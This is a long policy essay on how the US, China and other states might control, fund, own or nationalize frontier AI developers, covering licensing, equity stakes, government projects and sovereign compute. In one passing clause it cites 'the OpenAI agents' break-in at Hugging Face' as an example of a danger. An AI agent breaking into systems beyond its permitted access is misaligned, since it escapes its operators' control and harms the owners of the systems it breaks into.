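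A president could also put loyal people in charge of a licensing office, but written reasons and a quick hearing before a judge would make abuse harder to hide. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models if the law protected developers from favouritism. Congress could allow a suspension of perhaps a week, after which the government would have to show its evidence to a court or let the model return. Developers would also have less reason to hide problems from officials, a danger Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress raised after the shutdown.

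### Will foreign users turn to Chinese models?

European politicians reacted quickly to the shutdown. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. The lawyer Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the shutdown was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, which seems right, since Americans lost access too. But the reason for a shutdown may not matter to customers who need the model every day.

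Some critics go further and claim that uncertain access will push foreign users towards Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. This reasoning is sound, though limited. Once a company has downloaded the weights, no government can remotely switch off its copy, and Kimi K2.7 could already do the work described in Amazon's report.

But politicians' complaints don't show that customers moved. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the easiest substitute for Fable 5 was an older version of Claude. A company that wants to run a large open-weight model itself has to pay for chips and staff, and it may worry about hidden flaws in the model. The pressure to switch is likely to be strongest for organisations that need reliable service more than the best model, such as hospitals and banks. They could also choose European open-weight models. Guaranteed notice before any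 non-emergency cut-off would give them less reason to leave American developers.

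## Could governments take ownership of frontier AI, and would it help?

The US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 without owning any shares in Anthropic. An owner could also choose the managers, decide what the company trains and collect some of the profit. But a government can hold shares that bring in money and give it no say in how the company is run.

### From influence to ownership

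In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke argued that the United States was unlikely to nationalize AI developers outright. They expected soft nationalization, in which a government gradually gains control over private companies without owning them, through measures such as reporting rules, security requirements, licences and government appointees on company boards. Officials mainly want a say over uses that affect national security, and buying whole companies is an expensive way to get it.

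That argument is convincing as long as officials treat AI as an important but fairly normal technology. But the price and the lawsuits would probably matter much less to a president who believed one company was about to build something that could decide a war.

The Cairo Review describes a similar path in three stages, with nationalization as a last resort if they fail or a crisis strikes.

| Stage | What the government gains | US measures so far |
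|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Knowledge of what developers are training and what their models can do | Biden's reporting rules; CAISI's testing agreements |
| Conditional permission | A say over who may use a model, and when | The Fable 5 licence requirement; the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Models built into classified work, with the state first in line | Contracts for classified networks; Anthropic's engineers at the NSA |
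| Nationalization | Ownership and full control | None |

The United States has not followed this order. Claude became available on the Pentagon's classified systems in late 2024, long before the government took any model off the market. The government has also reversed some steps. Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules, and the Commerce Department lifted the Fable 5 controls. The stages are more useful as a list of the kinds of control a government can have.

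The Cairo Review also names four events that could push Washington towards the third stage or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology.
- Officials learn about a major advance too late, or can't evaluate it themselves.
- The armed forces come to depend on frontier models.
- A rival makes a breakthrough or pairs frontier models with its own military in a threatening way.

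Milder versions of the first three had happened by the end of 2026: Mythos, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, and the use of Claude in Maven. The government responded with testing, licences and new suppliers, and has so far got most of what it wanted without buying an AI company.

Full ownership would also be very expensive. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic alone at almost $2 trillion in November 2026, more than the $1.5 trillion defence budget the administration was seeking. For that price the government would get the company's model weights and chips, but the engineers could resign. Still, the idea has reached Congress, where a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review.

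### The equity proposals of 2026

Taking only part of a company is much cheaper. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), Trump said on 5 June that the government might take direct stakes in leading AI companies and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic was not taking part. Trump called the plan a "partnership" and promised to meet the companies the following week. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, pointed out that the plan had no clear legal mechanism.

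A more specific offer came from the industry. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman had floated the idea of leading AI companies each giving 5% of their equity to a US sovereign fund. OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 was $852 billion, so its share would have been worth:

5% × $852 billion = $42.6 billion

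This comes to roughly $125 for each of about 342 million US residents. A fund that kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value each year could give each person about $5 annually. By comparison, the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, paid each eligible resident $1,000 in 2025. A 5% stake in Anthropic at its November valuation would add nearly $100 billion, or about $290 per resident. These sums could grow a great deal if AI companies took over a large part of the economy, but today they would hardly compensate anyone for losing a job.

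Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, using the tax system to give the government half of each large AI firm and seats on its board, so that the public could "stop what's bad" as well as share the gains, CNA reported. Two law professors have proposed a milder version, a tax that companies pay in stock instead of cash. One of them, Jeremy Bearer-Friend, said it would not give the government a controlling stake. Anthropic was exploring a "digital dividend", in which taxes on the AI sector would fund cash payments to Americans and the government would take no stake in the companies.

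The closest precedent is the US government's stake in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for the chipmaker's chief executive to resign, and within days he announced that the government would take about 10% of the company in return for up to $8.9 billion. Intel had already been awarded this money in grants, so Trump could ask for shares in exchange for a payment the company was counting on. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Frontier developers aren't waiting for a comparable federal grant, so to get shares from them a president would need new money, a new tax law or some other means of pressure, such as contracts and export licences.

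| Form of stake | Who has used or proposed it | Value if applied to OpenAI | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Altman | $42.6 billion | Little or none |
| 10%, voting with the board | Trump, for Intel | $85.2 billion | Little |
| Golden share | Trump, for U.S. Steel | Almost nothing | A veto over certain decisions |
| 50% with board seats | Sanders | $426 billion | Probably decisive |

The golden share deserves more attention in the debate about AI. It gives the government no meaningful profit but lets it block particular decisions. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government block a sale to foreign owners or the transfer of model weights abroad. A government mainly worried about security would gain more from a golden share than from $42.6 billion in ordinary shares.

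The Trump administration has kept buying into companies and had stakes in 41 by December 2026, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. None of the deals it lists involves a frontier developer. In late November Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia, Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported. He had told CNBC that he was worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

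### Can a shareholder regulate fairly?

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reuters that a government with shares would care less about protecting the public and more about making its investment pay off. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute compares such a government to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

The sums make this a serious objection. Suppose the government owned 5% of a developer worth $2 trillion, and ordering the developer to withdraw a model would cut its share price by a tenth. The government would lose $10 billion, about a thousand times the lowest estimate of CAISI's annual budget. A president who had boasted about the investment might not want to explain that loss, even though officials would not lose the money personally.

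The government could hold non-voting shares in an AI company through an independent fund. Officials could not then use shareholder votes to choose the company's managers or punish its critics, and the company could not lobby them as part-owners. But the fund would still lose money whenever a regulator delayed a product, so the government would still have a financial conflict of interest.

The financial conflict also predates these proposals. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, which works much like a large non-voting stake in every profitable American company, and it still regulates them. A further 5% would add to its existing interest in the industry's success. The new elements would be a public daily share price and the possibility of owning some developers but not others.

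The second danger is more worrying. If the government owned part of OpenAI and xAI but nothing of Anthropic, even its justified decisions against Anthropic would look suspicious. Altman's version avoids this by including all the leading companies. A general tax also avoids it, without anyone having to manage a portfolio.

Shares could also make regulation stricter, because those a company gives to a friendly president will pass to the next one. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, who thinks a future president who wants to regulate the industry could use stakes in the AI supply chain as leverage. Several former Biden officials have proposed turning the portfolio into a formal investment fund, and Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections.

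### When does ownership beat a contract?

Full ownership has a different justification from a 5% stake. *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997), by the economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, analyzes when a government should run a service itself, with prisons as the main example. It assumes that no contract can cover everything. For instance, a private prison can save money by hiring less experienced guards if the contract doesn't mention experience.

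In their model, the person running the service can put effort into cutting costs, which also harms quality in ways the contract doesn't cover, and into improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without permission and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, the owner has to negotiate a higher price with the government, and gets half the value. A public employee needs approval for both, and the government could carry out part of any idea without the employee, so the employee gets an even smaller share.

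Here is an example with invented figures, in millions of dollars. Finding a way to save 100 takes effort worth 60 and causes hidden harm of *h*, which is below 100. Finding an improvement worth 60 takes effort worth 25. The government could get half the value of an employee's idea without that employee, and the government and the employee split the other half equally.

- A private owner gains 100 − 60 = 40 from cutting costs and 30 − 25 = 5 from the improvement, so the owner does both. Society gains (100 − 60 − *h*) + (60 − 25) = 75 − *h*.
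- A public employee would get at most a quarter of 100, or 25, for cutting costs, and a quarter of 60, or 15, for the improvement. Neither is worth the effort, so nothing changes and society gains 0.

Public ownership is better than private ownership if the hidden harm is above 75, and worse if it is below. It also looks better when improvements are worth little. If the government can ban the harmful shortcut by contract or law, the case for public ownership largely disappears, because the private owner can then make only useful changes.

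Frontier AI is a difficult case because private ownership encourages both harmful cost-cutting and fast improvement, and both effects are large. A private developer could save money by spending less on protecting its model weights or on testing a model that only its staff use. The harm might far exceed the saving, and outsiders might never notice the shortcuts. But fast improvement is the main reason anyone wants these models, and public ownership would weaken the incentives for it.

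The model therefore supports public control where hidden shortcuts are most dangerous and private work elsewhere. The United States already does something like this with nuclear weapons research. The Energy Department owns Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but a private partner runs it. For AI, the government could own highly secure data centres and let developers train their most dangerous models there.

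The three economists' basic model also assumes that the government wants what is good for the public. If officials wanted to use an AI model against their opponents, government ownership would make things worse.

### Predictions of a government project

Some people expect the US government to go well beyond secure data centres. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in its 2024 report for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win the race to AGI.

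The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to quantify such predictions in a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, some of them former defence and intelligence staff. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe the results in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*.

Participants had to assume that somebody in the United States builds the first AI system that makes research on AI methods ten times faster by the end of 2035, and to estimate the chance that a government-led project does it. A project counted only if the government decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model to use as it saw fit. Strict regulation did not count, and neither did buying the model afterwards.

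The average answer was 34%. The policy experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants split the total among five kinds of project:

- a consortium in which the government coordinates several developers or laboratories (14%)
- a contract with a single private developer (9%)
- a government laboratory that does everything itself (4%)
- nationalization of a developer partway through (4%)
- a legal order that compels a developer to build the system (3%)

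The two coercive options, nationalization and a legal order, make up only 7 of the 34 percentage points. Participants thought the government would rather work with willing companies, partly because it lacks the expertise to replace them. They put the chance that a successful government project would be under military or intelligence control at 46%, so the overall chance of that outcome is about 16%.

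Anderson-Samways and Delaney also collected 35 past American innovations to see how often the government had led. The government had led 78% of very expensive projects, 57% of dual-use technologies and only 23% of earlier AI breakthroughs. Their statistical tool gives an overall figure of 59% if all five groups of cases count equally. After seeing these figures, the participants mostly raised their estimates a little, although none of the cases involved nationalization.

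The workshop had only eleven participants, their average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, and they barely changed their minds after talking to each other. The economist Sebastien Laye claimed in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that the workshop had confirmed that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible. The workshop's estimates don't support that claim, because participants considered a consortium the most likely form, and the workshop paper compares a consortium to the Manhattan Project. Laye preferred a partnership between government and companies like the one that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, in which the government would set goals, fund some research and provide security.

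Several participants had said that the political climate did not support coercion, but in 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and Lutnick took Fable 5 offline. These events make compulsion look less far-fetched, although Hegseth wanted different terms for an existing model and was not asking Anthropic to build a new one.

But the government moved no closer to running a project of its own, though Aschenbrenner's forecast runs until the end of 2028. Developers still decide when to start and stop training, and agencies buy access to the results. Four participants had warned that slow-moving officials might run out of time if the technology arrived within several years, and that seems more likely now than it did then. The 34% estimate is rough, but on the workshop's strict definition the right figure today is probably lower.

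### For and against a single project

Security is the most practical argument for a government project. RAND, a think tank that often works for the Pentagon, found that developers may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing model weights (cited in Hastings-Woodhouse). RAND defined five levels of security, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) found that no developer had reached the third, which protects against criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

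Government custody is not safe either. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and attackers used one of them to shut down computers in British hospitals. The government can also help guard a private data centre without owning it.

The second argument is that a single project would end the race between American developers. Its managers could stop for six months to fix a safety problem without losing customers to a competitor. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the Western projects would reduce competition among them, but that China might see the result as a military threat and race harder. Forethought was more worried about concentrated power, because a single project would have no competitors to limit what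 its leaders could do. It tentatively opposed the idea.

Forethought's point about China seems right, particularly if the government presents its project as a way to win a race, as the commission did. A less drastic way to slow domestic competition would be for Congress to give developers an antitrust exemption so they could agree on pauses and safety standards. Several developers asked for something close to this in September 2026.

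The third argument is legitimacy. A technology that could change everyone's life should perhaps answer to voters, who did not choose the people running the AI companies. But a secret government project answers to very few people. Only a handful of members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A regulated company whose products the public can use and criticise may be more accountable than a classified programme.

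Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should start a project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. The first is a set of reporting rules and warning channels. A worried engineer could also file a formal dissent, and a representative would argue the case so that the engineer could stay anonymous. The other six are:

- pause rules, with risk limits fixed in advance and checkpoints that the team can't pass until it has made a positive case that the next step is safe
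- a board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to block the training of new models
- internal auditors and a separate team that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint
- a group that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises, such as a theft of weights or a threat of attack
- research into ways to verify an international agreement
- limits on how much of the research AI systems may do themselves

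Most of these measures would work equally well for a private developer, and the White House Accord already asks for audits and a board committee. The pause rules are the hardest to rely on. Officials would probably start such a project because they feared that China was catching up, and that fear would be strongest when the rules required them to stop.

A government project could also shut out private competitors without nationalizing them. The Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use this power to give the project so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model, though it is unclear whether courts would allow it.

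### Open investment

Nick Bostrom once predicted that governments would try to nationalize a project close to superintelligence, and he has since argued for resisting nationalization. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation while people and governments worldwide buy shares. Even rival states could invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government would promise not to seize the company, and the company might spread its data centres across several countries to make seizure harder.

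Bostrom hopes that powerful people and foreign governments would protect a company they partly owned. He also claims that his model of global share ownership would be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and 1 if one person has everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, shared a national project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is slightly more equal.

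That comparison is about money more than control. Bostrom suggests different classes of share with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If 90% of the shares carried one vote, 9% carried ten and 1% carried a thousand, the top class would have 1,000 of every 1,180 votes, or about 85%. Millions of people could share the profits while the founders made nearly all the decisions.

Bostrom considers the present system a rough version of his model, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought it closer to that model. But the Fable 5 affair exposed a weakness, because a foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept the shares and lost access to the AI model overnight. The next Congress could also repeal a promise not to nationalize a company.

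### An allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies build frontier AI together with private companies. He ranks this option against a purely private project and an American national project.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
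| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the rows count equally, the allied project wins easily with 10 points, while the private and national projects tie at 16 (lower is better). But these scores are one researcher's judgements, and the last row matters more than the others because a partnership has to get started before it can be safe or peaceful.

His template is the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States developed with Lockheed Martin and several allies. The terms on which each ally got technology and aircraft depended on how much it paid. The programme became notorious for delays and cost overruns, which would be a bigger problem in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year.

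Belfield gives three main reasons for the United States to include allies and companies. The first is cost, since he expected the largest training clusters to need hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan suggests that private investors have been more willing to pay than he assumed. The second reason, which has held up better, is that Dutch, Taiwanese, Japanese and South Korean companies make essential parts of the chip supply chain. This gives these allies bargaining power, and they could in principle support a project without the United States. The third is that a shared project would be safer and harder to misuse, because allies would expect to be consulted and several countries would debate it in public. Belfield accepts that joint decisions and extra security risks are disadvantages of sharing.

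Trust is a larger obstacle now than in 2024, because the Fable 5 order cut off allied users along with everyone else. An ally would want a guarantee of access that an American official could not cancel at short notice. Belfield recommends starting with a small pilot and adding money only if it works. A shared data centre in an allied country would be a sensible first test, since the host government would physically control the machines.

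## How do China and other states pursue frontier AI?

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier. Some assessments put the best Chinese open-weight models three to six months behind the leading American ones, and Epoch AI's broader estimate is closer to seven months, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. As in the United States, private companies build most of these models. The Chinese Communist Party and the state it controls could take over any of these companies, but so far they have influenced them through money, rules and infrastructure. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize companies it can already direct.

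### How China steers its developers

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published AI Plus, a policy to spread AI through science, industry, public services and government, with a target of more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. According to The Cairo Review, the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, provides for the compute this requires through government purchases of computing services, the leasing of compute, and a national system to monitor and distribute computing power. The agency that oversees China's central state-owned companies has also pushed them to invest more in compute. AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan both put more emphasis on getting people to use AI than on building the single most capable model.

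DeepSeek grew without much of this help. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and long turned away outside investors. He changed his mind in 2026 because he wanted money for more compute and better employee benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. This suggests that public compute had not met the company's needs.

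The state still influenced DeepSeek in other ways. The company had to register its chatbot, like other companies, and the chatbot refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated technical problems. V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, runs on Huawei chips, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. But running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek no longer needs Nvidia's chips.

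*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) describes wide use of DeepSeek's models across the public and private sectors. Procurement still gives the Chinese state less leverage over the company than one might expect, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. An agency can download them for free and pay another company to install them.

DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in its first outside funding round, in mid-2026. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* says most investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. The one exception was the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which invested directly, kept its voting rights and can sell at any time. Reuters reported these terms but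 could not verify them.

A Chinese luggage maker provided some of the only public evidence about the price. It told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which values the company at about 351 billion yuan, or $52 billion. Liang himself put in about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan. If the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the 10 billion and 5 billion they were considering, at most 15 billion was left for the state fund and everyone else:

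15 ÷ 351 ≈ 4.3%

The state can't outvote Liang with a stake of that size, but it gets a shareholder's vote, and presumably a shareholder's information, which Tencent doesn't have. The state's share may have grown in October, when DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors including some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

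Controls on people are the most intrusive measure. Some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, now need official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and managers of state companies. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays that by late September officials had told several specialists that their spouses and children needed approval too. Two weeks earlier, China had introduced broader exit bans, which The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes.

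China also blocks foreign deals. Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI company that had started in China and moved to Singapore. China demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country during the investigation.

In October 2026 China proposed export limits on some advanced models, according to Infostart's *Csúnyán odavágott Kínának az USA AI-ügyben, nem is maradt el a válasz* (2026). *США запретили федеральным ведомствам использовать DeepSeek* (2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the limits under consideration cover 23 AI-related technologies, including chip designs. They could greatly affect DeepSeek, because Liang has told investors that he wants to keep publishing his models. If publishing weights counted as an export, officials could decide which models he released.

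### Do Chinese developers work for the military?

The Cairo Review argues that there is no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in their country's military-industrial complex, whereas US forces use Claude and other American models. But in June 2025 a senior State Department official anonymously told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. The official, who gave no public proof, said this support went beyond letting them use its published models.

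The best public evidence comes from procurement notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. They leave little doubt that the PLA wants to use commercial models. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, draw on thousands of AI-related documents from three years. Some examples:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a training range for hackers that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack".
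- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy, to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signals.
- In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, compare images and analyse flight paths.
- Other notices asked for DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack".

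A procurement request doesn't show that anyone delivered the system or that it worked. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they can't measure how much the PLA uses AI. Cheung and Lau found only dozens of notices naming DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all of those tenders, according to BusinessWorld. Most of the AI requests in *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had modest budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. That looks more like many small experiments than a single large programme.

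The notices contain much less information about the developers. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau examined, but the main company they describe, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computing equipment based on Huawei's processors. CSET similarly found that almost three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI-related products to the PLA reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts. But CSET counted suppliers in general, not just model developers, and a company can install DeepSeek's model on a server without DeepSeek's help.

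Some Chinese military researchers seem to know DeepSeek's models mainly from reading about them. Experts at a PLA artillery academy thought R1 was too large for small vehicles and recommended V3 as more compact, although R1 is built on V3 and is the same size. Others worried about unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively, and about tests with too few samples. The police are trying DeepSeek out in video surveillance, but mostly use it to draft documents.

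The evidence therefore supports only a narrow version of the Cairo Review's claim. There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has sent engineers to a military agency, as Anthropic reportedly did with the NSA. But secret contracts would not appear on a public platform, and Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. Even if a developer does not work with the army, the army can still use any of its models that it can download.

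### Would heavier steering slow China down?

According to the Cairo Review, China's main risk is that the state will gradually come to direct its AI developers too closely. Developers need skilled engineers, contact with foreign researchers and room to experiment. Officials can order a company to cooperate, but this won't by itself produce good ideas. A developer that spends its time reporting to ministries could fall behind even with plenty of state-provided compute.

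Travel limits are a good test of this argument because they affect the people China most needs. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that China had done a "very good job" of bringing researchers home, but that these might now be one-way journeys. He could see why China would want to stop American companies from hiring them with enormous salaries. The limits probably keep some of today's leading engineers in China, but they also give Chinese students in California a reason not to return, and ambitious engineers in Beijing a reason to leave before they become important enough to be restricted.

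So far there is little sign of a slowdown. DeepSeek released V4 and raised more than $23 billion in 2026, while the travel limits were in force. But losing recruits would take years to affect the quality of models. The failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips is better evidence for The Cairo Review's view, since it apparently delayed a particular product. Even that delay may have been worthwhile to Beijing, which wants to be able to train models if the United States cuts off China's access to American chips completely.

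China's steering of its AI companies also hurts them abroad. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, under the same 2018 law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The department cited the Chinese government's "extensive authority" to get into private companies' systems, according to Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026). Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

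Private customers have been less worried. A congressional investigation found that several American companies use Chinese models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the maker of the programming tool Cursor built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. A company that runs these models on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China, although it can't rule out hidden flaws in them.

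### Countries without a leading developer

Other governments have no frontier developer to steer. Many of them want sovereign AI, meaning models or compute they can rely on without another state's permission. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The paper projected that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and Chinese companies nearly $100 billion, both much more than the sums below.

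| Place | Strategy | Money | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Expertise and testing, through UK AISI | About £66 million a year | Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 chips | Access to leading US models before release |
| European Union | Public compute, in "gigafactories" | More than €20 billion | Five sites planned by 2027, each with over 100,000 chips | Still at the planning stage in November 2025 |
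| France | A national champion, Mistral | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | 18,000 Nvidia chips in its first planned cluster | Competitive models, somewhat behind the frontier |
| United Arab Emirates | State-backed capital and foreign partners | $15.2 billion from Microsoft, planned for 2023–2029 | A one-gigawatt site, with 200 megawatts due in 2026 | Large data centres that need US export licences |
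| South Korea | A state-funded national model | About 530 billion won ($380 million) | Chips that the state supplies or rents for the teams | Two of five teams eliminated in January 2026 |

The British approach costs the least. London is home to Google DeepMind, but an American company owns it, so Britain has focused on understanding other people's models. UK AISI's budget is about one three-thousandth of what American companies were expected to spend in 2025. Britain gets early warning of new dangers and some influence over how developers test for them, but not a model it can keep using if the owner withdraws it.

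The EU's five gigafactories would greatly increase Europe's compute, with at least 500,000 chips in total. By comparison, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips in the October 2025 data that Abecassis and colleagues use, though those data miss many machines. But xAI's Colossus had 200,000 chips in March 2025, twice as many as one gigafactory would have two years later. Europe could well end up with enough compute for universities and start-ups, but too little in any one place to train a leading model.

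France has relied on a private company, Mistral, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted it energetically, and the French armed forces have signed an agreement to use its models. Mistral also depends on foreign money. The largest investor in its 2025 funding round was ASML, a Dutch company that makes machines for chip factories, which paid €1.3 billion for a stake of about 11%. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, about a quarter of DeepSeek's value a year later.

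The Gulf states use their money and cheap energy to attract American companies. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building a data centre called Stargate UAE for OpenAI and other partners. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which would use more than sixteen times as much power as Colossus did in March 2025. The United States had influence over the project from the beginning because it licenses the export of the chips. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Physical control of the buildings may help the Emirates in a dispute, but they would still need American licences for new chips every few years.

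South Korea's programme was the strictest about what counts as a national model. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, and planned to drop the weakest at regular intervals. In January 2026 it eliminated two teams, NC AI and Naver, the country's largest internet company. Naver's entry was disqualified because it included a component from Alibaba's Qwen. Dropping Naver fit the goal of independence but removed one of the strongest competitors. The programme's whole budget is less than the $480 million that Abecassis and colleagues give as the cost of training one model, xAI's Grok 4.

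### Getting access to restricted American models

The most capable American models are sometimes not for sale. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so foreign governments depended on its goodwill for access. UK AISI was able to test Mythos Preview and later GPT-6 Astra. It tested Astra without some of its safeguards, which was more access than an ordinary paying customer would have had. But permission to test a model doesn't include permission to use it for other work, such as repairing the health service's computers.

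The European Commission can legally demand access to a model, but it can't make a developer offer one in Europe. It therefore has the least power over a model like Mythos Preview, which a developer can withhold from European customers.

Foreign governments can also lose access overnight. The Commerce Department's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered British and Chinese officials alike, and the terms for lifting it did not protect allied governments from another shutdown.

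China is in a much worse position. According to The Cairo Review, Mythos was the main reason for discussing an AI dialogue at the Trump-Xi summit in Beijing in May, but sharing even a defensive version with China would be "politically radioactive" in Washington. American investigators say Chinese developers have used fake accounts to distill American models. This works less well against a model that only a few dozen known partners can access. InternetUA cites a report that Chinese regulators were investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' questions on to Claude.

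### A multinational project without the United States

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle-sized countries build frontier models together. They define these "bridge powers" as states with considerable talent and compute but too little to keep up alone. Unlike the allied partnership Belfield suggested, theirs would not need the United States as a member.

They argue that a country makes itself vulnerable either by buying American or Chinese models and becoming dependent on them, or by avoiding them and falling behind. Running a model costs more as more people use it, so each country can pay for its own users. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many people use the model, so it makes sense for countries to share it.

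The Blueprint projects hardware and training costs from recent trends, with the cost of training runs multiplying by 2.4 each year and the cost of clusters by 1.9.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
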